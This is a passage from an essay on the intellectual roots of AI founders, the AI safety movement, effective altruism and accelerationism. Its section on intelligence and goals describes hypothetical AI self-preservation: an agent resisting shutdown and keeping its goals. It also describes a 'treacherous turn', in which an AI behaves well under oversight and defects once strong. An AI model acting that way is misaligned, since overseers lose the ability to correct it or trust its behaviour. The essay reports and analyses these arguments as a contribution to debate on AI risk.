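The 2009 post also shows that Legg still accepted part of Kurzweil's argument. He wrote that he had always been a bit sceptical of the claim that computing power grows double exponentially. He found some evidence for it after plotting the speeds of the fastest computers over fifty years, but he doubted that this growth would last much longer. By then he thought that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle, and that the open question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. On that question he cited neuroscience, which suggested that the brain used a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and computer scientists already understood such methods fairly well.

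Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the post that Legg could not be so confident without explaining why other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that his sample was probably biased. The exchange concerned Legg's own evidence rather than Kurzweil's. Legg had kept the forecast that Kurzweil inspired but changed most of his reasons for it.

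### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky and two supporters, not Kurzweil, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Kurzweil joined its board later but never adopted its central fear, that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its builders had designed it with great care to be safe. The institute came to hold this view after Yudkowsky changed his mind about the dangers of AI. In 2010 Kurzweil still rejected it, as did Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom.

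In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran. The first took place at Stanford University, and six more followed by 2012. Only Kurzweil spoke at all seven. Other speakers included Vernor Vinge and the extropian Max More, but also the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the science journalist John Horgan, both critics of such ideas, so speaking there did not imply agreement. *The making of Anthropic* lists Chris Olah, who spoke in 2012, among the company's seven co-founders, but his talk shows only that he and Kurzweil took part in the same conference.

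The Summit mattered more to DeepMind, because it led to funding. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, and through it they met Thiel, who became one of their first investors. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis told a Stanford audience the business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. British venture capitalists were "quite confused". Thiel had supported a conference on roughly that subject for four years, so he needed less explanation. Kurzweil helped create the conference, so he played some part in DeepMind's funding, but the investment doesn't show that Thiel learned his views from Kurzweil.

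Legg already knew these circles well. His thesis had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to about fifty people at a meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. That year Legg also criticised the Singularity Institute for staking everything on one centrally coordinated and provably correct design. He proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. He credits Kurzweil with the forecast, but his worry about AI could have come from any of these contacts or from his own reasoning.

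### Singularity University and Google

Kurzweil had a larger part in Singularity University, which he founded in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the XPRIZE technology competitions. It grants no degrees and mainly teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-growing technologies. *Conversations with Maya*, a sponsored feature in Science News, identifies Kurzweil as the university's chancellor. At the end of 2012, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute sold the Summit and its own name to the university. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and continued to work on the dangers of AI.

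Diamandis calls Kurzweil "My Mentor" in the full title of his newsletter article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also cites Kurzweil by name. Both men have helped spread Kurzweil's ideas among investors and entrepreneurs, but neither runs a laboratory that builds leading AI models.

Google does build them, and has employed Kurzweil since 2012. The Science News feature calls him a director of engineering, while his publisher's author page, Penguin's *Ray Kurzweil*, calls him a "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". The second title suggests that Google values his predictions as well as his engineering. But he had spent decades on machine reading and speech recognition, which gave the company an ordinary reason to hire him, so his job there doesn't show that its leaders took their beliefs from his books. It also adds no evidence of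 his influence on Legg, who had read him more than a decade before Google bought DeepMind and the two became colleagues.

Suleyman, the third founder of DeepMind, now runs Microsoft's AI division. In the opening pages of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calls the book "essential reading for anyone wanting to understand our exponential times". This is a promotional endorsement, published fourteen years after he co-founded DeepMind. It shows that he admires the sequel, but not that Kurzweil influenced him when he entered the field.

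### What other founders remember

The evidence that Kurzweil influenced Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is second-hand. His sister Daniela, a co-founder of the company, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that he first became interested in AI in college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The dates fit, since the book came out in 2005 and he took his first degree in 2006, but she was recalling what her brother had read some twenty years earlier.

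Amodei has described other starting points for his work. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he had wanted to understand biological systems in order to cure disease. Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, traces his direction to a personal tragedy. In 2017 he told Wiblin, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had long thought about how intelligence worked. He had first studied the brain to understand it, and moved to AI once the technology had begun to work.

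These accounts can all be true. A student might read Kurzweil, choose biology because of illness and turn to AI later. But if the book did interest Amodei in AI, he still studied salamander retinas at Princeton first, and started working on AI only in 2014, at the Chinese company Baidu. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that the progress of neural networks around 2012 had impressed him. That explains the timing of his move much better than a book he had read as a student.

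The 2017 interview also shows why resemblance to Kurzweil proves little about his influence. Amodei argued that human intelligence had produced every technology people have, and that this intelligence is more or less fixed. A machine that matched or exceeded it would therefore speed up everything else, and might eventually give people control over their own biology. Kurzweil could have written this, and the first half is close to Good. But Amodei introduced it as "a standard argument" that many people already knew, and people can pick up an idea that familiar from colleagues without learning who first proposed it. He also didn't go as far as Kurzweil or Good, preferring to talk about AGI instead of superintelligence because nobody knew whether a machine would "rocket past" the human level.

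Hassabis is the main counterexample. At Stanford in June 2026 he said that he had probably read too much science fiction as a teenager. He also named *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, and biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. He said that AI had been his goal for more than thirty years, so by his account it began before the summer of 1996. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared in 1999, too late to have given him the goal, although Kurzweil had published an earlier book on AI in 1990. Hassabis does use Kurzweil's best-known word, "singularity". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he told Google's developer conference in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he repeated the phrase at Stanford. By then the word had been in use for decades, and he had spoken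 at a conference named after it.

DeepMind's founders shared the aim of building AGI but came to it from different sources. Legg came to it through Kurzweil's forecast, and Hassabis through science fiction, Hofstadter and an interest in the big questions of science.

Recollections like these are weak evidence even when everyone is honest. Legg has dated his forecast to both 1999 and around 2001, and has restated a prediction of 2025 as even odds by 2028, although he had published the earlier figures himself. When people have given only spoken accounts, years later, there is no such record to check them against. Interviewers also look for a single starting point, and reading a book fits that better than years of gradual interest.

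It is even harder to show that a book changed what someone did. People who choose to read several hundred pages about intelligent machines are often already interested in them. Many thousands of people read Kurzweil and never founded an AI company, but nobody interviews them about it. Legg told Patel that good ideas are often "in the air", and that he found it very hard to say how AI would have developed without DeepMind. It is also hard to say what Legg would have done without Kurzweil.

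Founders' reasons for mentioning such a debt have changed as well. In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers because they feared other academics would label them cranks. Such researchers also had good reason to keep quiet about Kurzweil. By 2023 an early forecast of AGI made its author look far-sighted, so founders had more to gain from recalling one. Legg's post is less open to this doubt because he wrote it when the forecast could only harm his reputation. It confirms that he held the forecast early and had thought critically about Kurzweil's claims. The claim that the forecast began with Kurzweil's book rests on what Legg said in 2023.

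## The AI safety movement: rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The AI safety movement consists of people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence and fear that this could cause human extinction. Many are rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI. Others came from effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Still others are longtermists, who hold the related view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Yudkowsky did more than anyone to make extinction the movement's central fear, but at first he wanted a singularity as soon as possible. He took the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, not from Kurzweil.

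### From haste to alarm

In a mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing one of Vinge's books from the library and reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged seventeen, he published an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), his online announcement of the essay, offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

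Yudkowsky had an argument for building superintelligence quickly, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, it makes no difference what anyone does, so that case can be ignored. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it, and a superintelligence could find it for them. Building one is therefore right in the only case where the choice matters. Anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to accept that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was. The argument assumes that whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act is also what people mean by "right", and Yudkowsky later said he had not noticed the assumption.

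By 1998 he was still sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, an idea close to Hans Moravec's view of machines as our children. He wrote that his commitment to the singularity hardly changed as he varied the probabilities of such outcomes between 0 and 90 per cent.

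Yudkowsky had also come to fear molecular nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he describes growing up reading Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer who defended technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky learned to distrust anyone who wanted to regulate a new technology. Then, in 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that people could easily defend themselves against nanotechnology. He pointed out that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945, and realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He still wanted people to build AI quickly, but now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI" that would begin below human intelligence and redesign itself to become more intelligent. He hoped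 that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for it, and he wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and evade any that passed.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, no longer assumed that the outcome would be good by default. A "Friendly" AI would help people and not harm them, even after it had improved itself far beyond the human level. He argued that designers had to make the AI want to be friendly, because any restraint that relied on its being limited or misinformed would fail as it grew. He now described AI as an existential risk, Nick Bostrom's term for a threat that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, and noted that Bostrom had placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth on a list of eleven possible causes of sudden extinction.

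His hopes were as large as Kurzweil's. He imagined a superintelligence that might act as an operating system for the solar system, prevent anyone from harming anyone else, and offer each living person a six-billionth share of the solar system. He still opposed delay. He argued that people who panic about existential risks will prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk, because the first option seems to offer a way out, even though it carries an 85.5 per cent chance of disaster. He thought Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies made this mistake. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, he argued, so a ban would only leave AI to rogue states, then to small groups, and finally to a lone hacker. He expected the work on friendliness to take at most about a tenth as much programming time as the rest of the AI, and concluded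 that it would be best to build a Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough.

According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about how fast to build AI in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done. In 2001 he had admitted that an AI project might fail, but the possibility had not felt real to him. He now saw that good intentions, being the best available project, and clever reasons for taking a risk would not protect him from failure. The only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He also dates the start of his training as a rationalist to this moment, which helps explain why a man worried about AI went on to write hundreds of essays about how people fool themselves.

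Most of this history does not rest on Yudkowsky's memory alone, since surviving documents from 1996 to 2001 confirm his haste, his trust in ethical machines and his hostility to regulation. His account of late 2002 is a recollection from six years later, but it fits with the note on his website that calls everything he produced up to 2002 completely obsolete. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's mature outlook "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence itself. A person with that outlook will find the case for alarm easier to accept, but the case still has to be judged on its arguments.

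Yudkowsky eventually reversed his position on bans as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises their proposal as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have no end date. Yet they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help bring it about safely.

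Yudkowsky fully keeps only the second of Kurzweil's six assumptions, that intelligence is computation. He does not need the first, exponential progress, because he says his kind of singularity has little to do with Moore's law. He sees no benevolent direction in evolution. He used to agree that nobody could stop the process, but now he campaigns to stop it. He sees a role for people with improved brains, but he does not expect a merger with machines to save anyone. Above all, he rejects the assumption that the outcome will be good by default. He keeps the belief, from Vinge and I. J. Good, that a mind much better than ours would decide the future, and he still thinks that such a future could be wonderful.

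### Intelligence and goals

Two arguments connect superintelligence with catastrophe. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave them their standard form and their names.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. The two are "orthogonal" in the sense that they can vary independently, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could excel at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

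The natural objection to Bostrom's thesis is what Yudkowsky believed in 1997, that a machine that intelligent would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom answers with David Hume's theory that people need a desire as well as a belief to act. A machine could know that people value their lives and still not care. The thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, since a machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

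Someone who believes in objective moral truths can reply that people discover them with the same general reasoning they use for everything else, so a machine that reasoned better than we do about every other subject would probably reason better about morality too. That would make a moral superintelligence more likely without ruling out an immoral one. The orthogonality thesis is therefore hard to refute, partly because it is only a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a real machine a particular goal. The movement needs a further argument, about the goals that actual engineering produces, to show that the danger is probable as well as possible.

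The second argument, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its present goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill them. Matter, energy and computing power are also useful for most goals. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The machine has no hostility towards people, but it turns the whole solar system into computers to work on the proof, and humanity dies because people and their planet are made of material it can use.

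Bostrom also qualifies this argument. It applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future, and such an agent might still deliberately change its goals to win others' trust, or drop part of them to save memory. He avoids the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for the same tendencies, because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. Reasons of this kind can be outweighed by others. A machine much weaker than its makers, for example, may do best by cooperating with them, so the argument predicts conflict mainly when the machine is strong enough to win.

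That makes testing difficult. A machine with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or shut it down, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a machine stops pretending.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems and do not design them in the usual sense. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread people's genes. It produced creatures who like sweet tastes and sex, and who eventually became clever enough to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful could end up wanting something that merely went together with helpfulness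 during training. If the system were superintelligent, the first serious mistake might leave nobody to correct it.

This case for alarm depends on two claims, that training usually misses its target and that developers fail to notice in time. It doesn't depend on an exponential curve, a date, or machines being conscious or hating us, and a person who cares only about people now alive can accept it. The comparison with evolution leaves room to doubt both claims, because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine a system, retrain it and use one system to check another. If capabilities grow gradually, early failures may also be small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can learn only about weak systems from failures in systems too weak to defeat us, and that the methods won't really be tested until a system first becomes strong enough to do so. Much of their disagreement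 with more hopeful safety researchers is about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

### *Superintelligence* and the surveys

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller and spread these arguments far beyond the mailing lists. Fisher and Severini list Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among those who endorsed it. Bostrom largely avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had picked up too many utopian associations. He also rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's attempts to predict machine intelligence by extending a trend.

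Nick Bostrom replaced Kurzweil's trend with a ratio, in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. If improvement also gets easier, growth is faster than that, and if it gets much harder, growth slows down. The formula identifies the factors to argue about but doesn't predict a date.

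Bostrom used surveys to estimate when AI would reach human level. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this happening.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
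| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

*Median answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey.*

Fisher and Severini argue that singularitarian thinking probably shaped the surveys' forecasts, and that Bostrom's use of them hid this influence and made it look scientific. Only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of those who did came from conferences that the pollsters ran. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that people who think AGI is a meaningless topic are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

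The results for each group allow a partial check of this. The 68 per cent came from two very different kinds of conference. The philosophy conference attracted many critics of grand claims about AI, including the best known, Hubert Dreyfus, who was a main speaker in 2011. Only the 72 people from the AGI conferences, 42 per cent of the total, had clearly gathered because they believed in the goal. They gave the earliest even-odds date, 2040, but the most cited authors and the Greek researchers, who were not recruited at such conferences, gave 2050. Removing the enthusiasts therefore makes the forecast about ten years later, at mid-century.

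The check can't rule out bias within each group, since 71 of the 100 most cited authors never answered. Later surveys contacted many more researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 352 who replied gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 45 years, by about 2061. When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date moved up to 2047. Most of those invited did not answer these surveys either. Still, researchers well outside the original conferences also expected human-level AI within decades, so the choice of respondents did not create that expectation.

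Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they treat the surveys as a record of opinion, since a field can share a mistaken assumption that surveying more of its members will not reveal. But their claim about where the opinion came from goes beyond the evidence. Müller and Bostrom did not ask people why they held their views, and someone might expect human-level AI because of Vinge or Kurzweil, or because of progress in their own laboratory.

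The objection also matters less to *Superintelligence* than it first appears. Bostrom himself thought the median answers gave too little weight to late dates, and most of his book examines what would happen if a superintelligence existed and how people might control it. If the machines arrived in 2150, his arguments about goals would be as good or bad as they are now, but people would have more time to respond.

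### Effective altruism's separate root

Effective altruism began with a concern about poverty, and its founding ideas owe nothing to the singularity. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that we should prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries have the same duty towards children dying of hunger or disease on the other side of the world.

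Singer's argument gives people a reason to donate but no way to choose a charity. In 2007 two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to find the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The term "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when the Oxford groups needed a name for their joint organisation.

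The movement's concern for the far future came largely through Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people believe the opposite. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Singer had argued that distance in space does not matter morally, and longtermists say the same about distance in time.

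This line of thought met Yudkowsky's in Oxford and on the internet. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Ord worked there. But in 2012 Karnofsky, an effective altruist, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised donors not to support it. One of his arguments was that developers could build AI as a tool that suggests answers and leaves the action to people, as a map application does. By 2016 he had changed his mind, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped lead, had made the risks of advanced AI a priority. His case shows that the two movements, which had different origins, came together through argument, although a shared social circle surely helped as well.

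### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom had worked out the most striking version of the longtermist argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It begins as an argument for haste, because stars are already burning energy that could support life. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² calculations per second from each, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster means losing 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers could run human minds, his estimate for biological humans alone is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

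Bostrom concluded that a person who wants the greatest total happiness should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology, even though the argument seems to favour speed. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth one per cent of a billion years, or ten million years of delay. No realistic policy would delay technology for nearly that long, so safety is by far the higher priority. Bostrom still describes the 2003 result as showing that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

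The conclusion does not depend much on the number of stars, because more stars would make delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. Only the length of the future affects the comparison. But the argument does assume that it is a loss if people who could exist never do. Someone who thinks morality is about improving people's lives, not creating more happy people, can agree that extinction would be terrible for those who die and still give no weight to the 10³⁸ potential lives.

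Very large estimates of future lives also cause problems for people who accept them. If the future is worth 10³⁸ lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion seems to justify letting millions of people die now. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to two of the movement's critics, Brennan says that philosophers in these circles treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, not instructions to follow, and that few people devote a career to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, against one in a thousand for climate change. These figures are personal judgements, but if Ord is even roughly right about AI, concern for people alive today is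 enough to make the danger urgent, and longtermism only strengthens the case.

### Disagreements inside the movement

Brennan writes that it is not uncommon for effective altruists to take the risk from AI seriously while rejecting transhumanism and the extropian vision of spreading through space as new kinds of mind. Members call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument to its strange conclusions. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy support both causes that help people now and causes that mainly protect the future. Brennan admits that hardly anyone can give a principled reason for stopping at one point in an argument instead of the next. That is a weakness in a movement whose members pride themselves on reasoning, though stopping also protects them from acting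 on a mistake in a long chain of argument.

Bostrom caused a sharper disagreement in 2026, when he asked how soon superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody does, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

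In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it is built and goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, so life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If successful medicine added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

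At a 97 per cent risk, everyone almost certainly dies immediately, and the average stays above 40 years only because of the 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400. Few people would take that gamble, and fewer would want someone else to take it for them. Bostrom's later models are more cautious because they allow for the possibility that people value extra centuries less than the first few decades, and that safety research reduces the risk during a delay. In most cases, the best delay under these models is no more than a few years. Waiting makes most sense when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting usually achieves little. Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

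The two papers differ mainly in whom they count. The 2026 model counts only people alive now, about one in forty of whom die during each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. The 2003 paper also counts the people who could live over the next billion years, so a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the same delay. Bostrom had already noted in *Astronomical Waste* that people who count only existing lives have a stronger reason to care about speed.

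In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is an ally of Bostrom's who has worried about AI risk for years. Bostrom had tried to prevent that reading. In his preface to an online copy of the paper, he explains that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this for future work that might never get done. He also warns clearly that the best timing overall depends on factors the paper leaves out, but readers will probably remember the paper's figure of 97 per cent more than any other number in it.

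Members of the movement also disagree about whether anyone could enforce a long pause. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought no ban could work, but he now thinks survival depends on one. Ord is more hopeful about international politics than many people who share his fears. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. His hope depends on gradual progress, which would let people see the danger in the systems around them instead of having to extrapolate, and might lead governments that now dismiss the idea to want an agreement. If AI improves itself as suddenly as Good and the early Yudkowsky expected, the clearest warning might come too late for a treaty.

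## Accelerationists and market techno-optimists

Accelerationists want technology to advance faster, whereas Yudkowsky and his allies came to want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Many accelerationists think that slowing technology down is the real danger, but they disagree about whether people will benefit from speeding it up. The British philosopher Nick Land, who worked out the idea in the 1990s, thought that the process would dispense with human beings. His admirer Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, promises that it will make everyone rich.

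### Nick Land's runaway process

Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and philosophers who saw digital technology as revolutionary. In *Meltdown*, a talk he gave there in 1994, he told a story in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. It starts in the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation set off a boom in trade. Trade and machinery then drive each other ever faster and break up one empire after another, until markets learn to manufacture intelligence. He regarded humans as a "drag" on this process and predicted that nothing human would survive the near future.

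The talk mixes French philosophy with the slang of cyberpunk novels, and much of it is hard to paraphrase. Land explains the mechanism more plainly in his 2017 article *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat works by negative feedback, correcting every drift so that a room stays at the same temperature. Under positive feedback, each change brings about more of the same. Land thinks commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, in which each stimulates the other and nothing returns them to equilibrium. The loop "grows in order to grow", he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

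Kurzweil describes a similar loop between technology and investment, but he expects people to merge with their machines, while Land doesn't offer that or any other consolation. In an interview with Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Land said that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply, and that the acceleration is "a kind of entropy with speed attached" rather than progress. He thinks people can only cooperate with the process or resist it, and he recommends cooperating.

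The two men also worked from different sources. Land gave his talk years before Kurzweil published the law of accelerating returns. The word "accelerationism" goes back to a 1972 passage in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further, and "accelerate the process". In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said he had been guided for twenty years by the question of whether capitalism and AI are a single process heading for the same end. He named the technology writer Kevin Kelly as a key figure for drawing analogies in *Out of Control* between market economies and research on complex systems. Both involve order that arises without a planner, which the extropians called spontaneous order.

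In *Meltdown*, Land makes a forecast by listing thresholds in the years 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, so if the pattern continued, infinitely many thresholds would occur before 2012. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, like the curve that Michael Bess mistakenly attributed to Kurzweil. Land may have meant the list for dramatic effect. As a prediction it failed, although neural networks coincidentally made a leap that year.

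Land's general claim is harder to test because of how he defines capital. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would speed up technology while getting rid of capitalism. Land dismissed it, arguing that anything able to keep society accelerating must "by essence, be capital". On that definition, even a state laboratory that speeds up research is part of capital, so no example could count against his claim. The definition also leaves open whether governments can control the process, since a government could still close a laboratory that counts as capital.

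### From physics to politics

In May 2022 someone calling himself Beff Jezos, a joke on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, treats the movement as a reaction to fear inside the technology industry, where people who built AI had begun to warn about it. Early supporters included Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

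Verdon and a second founder, who calls himself bayeslord, set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no more work. Living things become more common because they do this especially well and make copies of themselves. Intelligence does the same job faster by spotting patterns that lead to resources. Verdon and bayeslord see companies and states as larger organisms made up of many people. In a capitalist economy these organisms compete for resources, which go to the ones that are useful to civilisation. The founders conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, that central control makes it less intelligent by suppressing the variety it needs to adapt, and that people should therefore let the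 process run and help it go faster.

They took their physics from Jeremy England, who studies matter that is constantly supplied with energy from outside. PPEH's *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* explains that England drew on the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who had argued that such matter tends to organise itself into more complex structures that dissipate more energy. England thought this could explain how life began, and in 2017 he published two experiments that supported the idea. It is a serious hypothesis, but it is far too limited to support e/acc's argument.

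England's reasoning begins with events running backwards. When billiard balls roll to a stop, friction turns their motion into heat. In principle, the atoms in the table could all happen to kick the balls back to where they started, but nobody will ever see it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an article on LessWrong, works through the theory that follows from this. The more entropy an event produces, the less likely its reversal is compared with the event itself. This gives a way to compare two possible outcomes from the same starting point. In simplified form,

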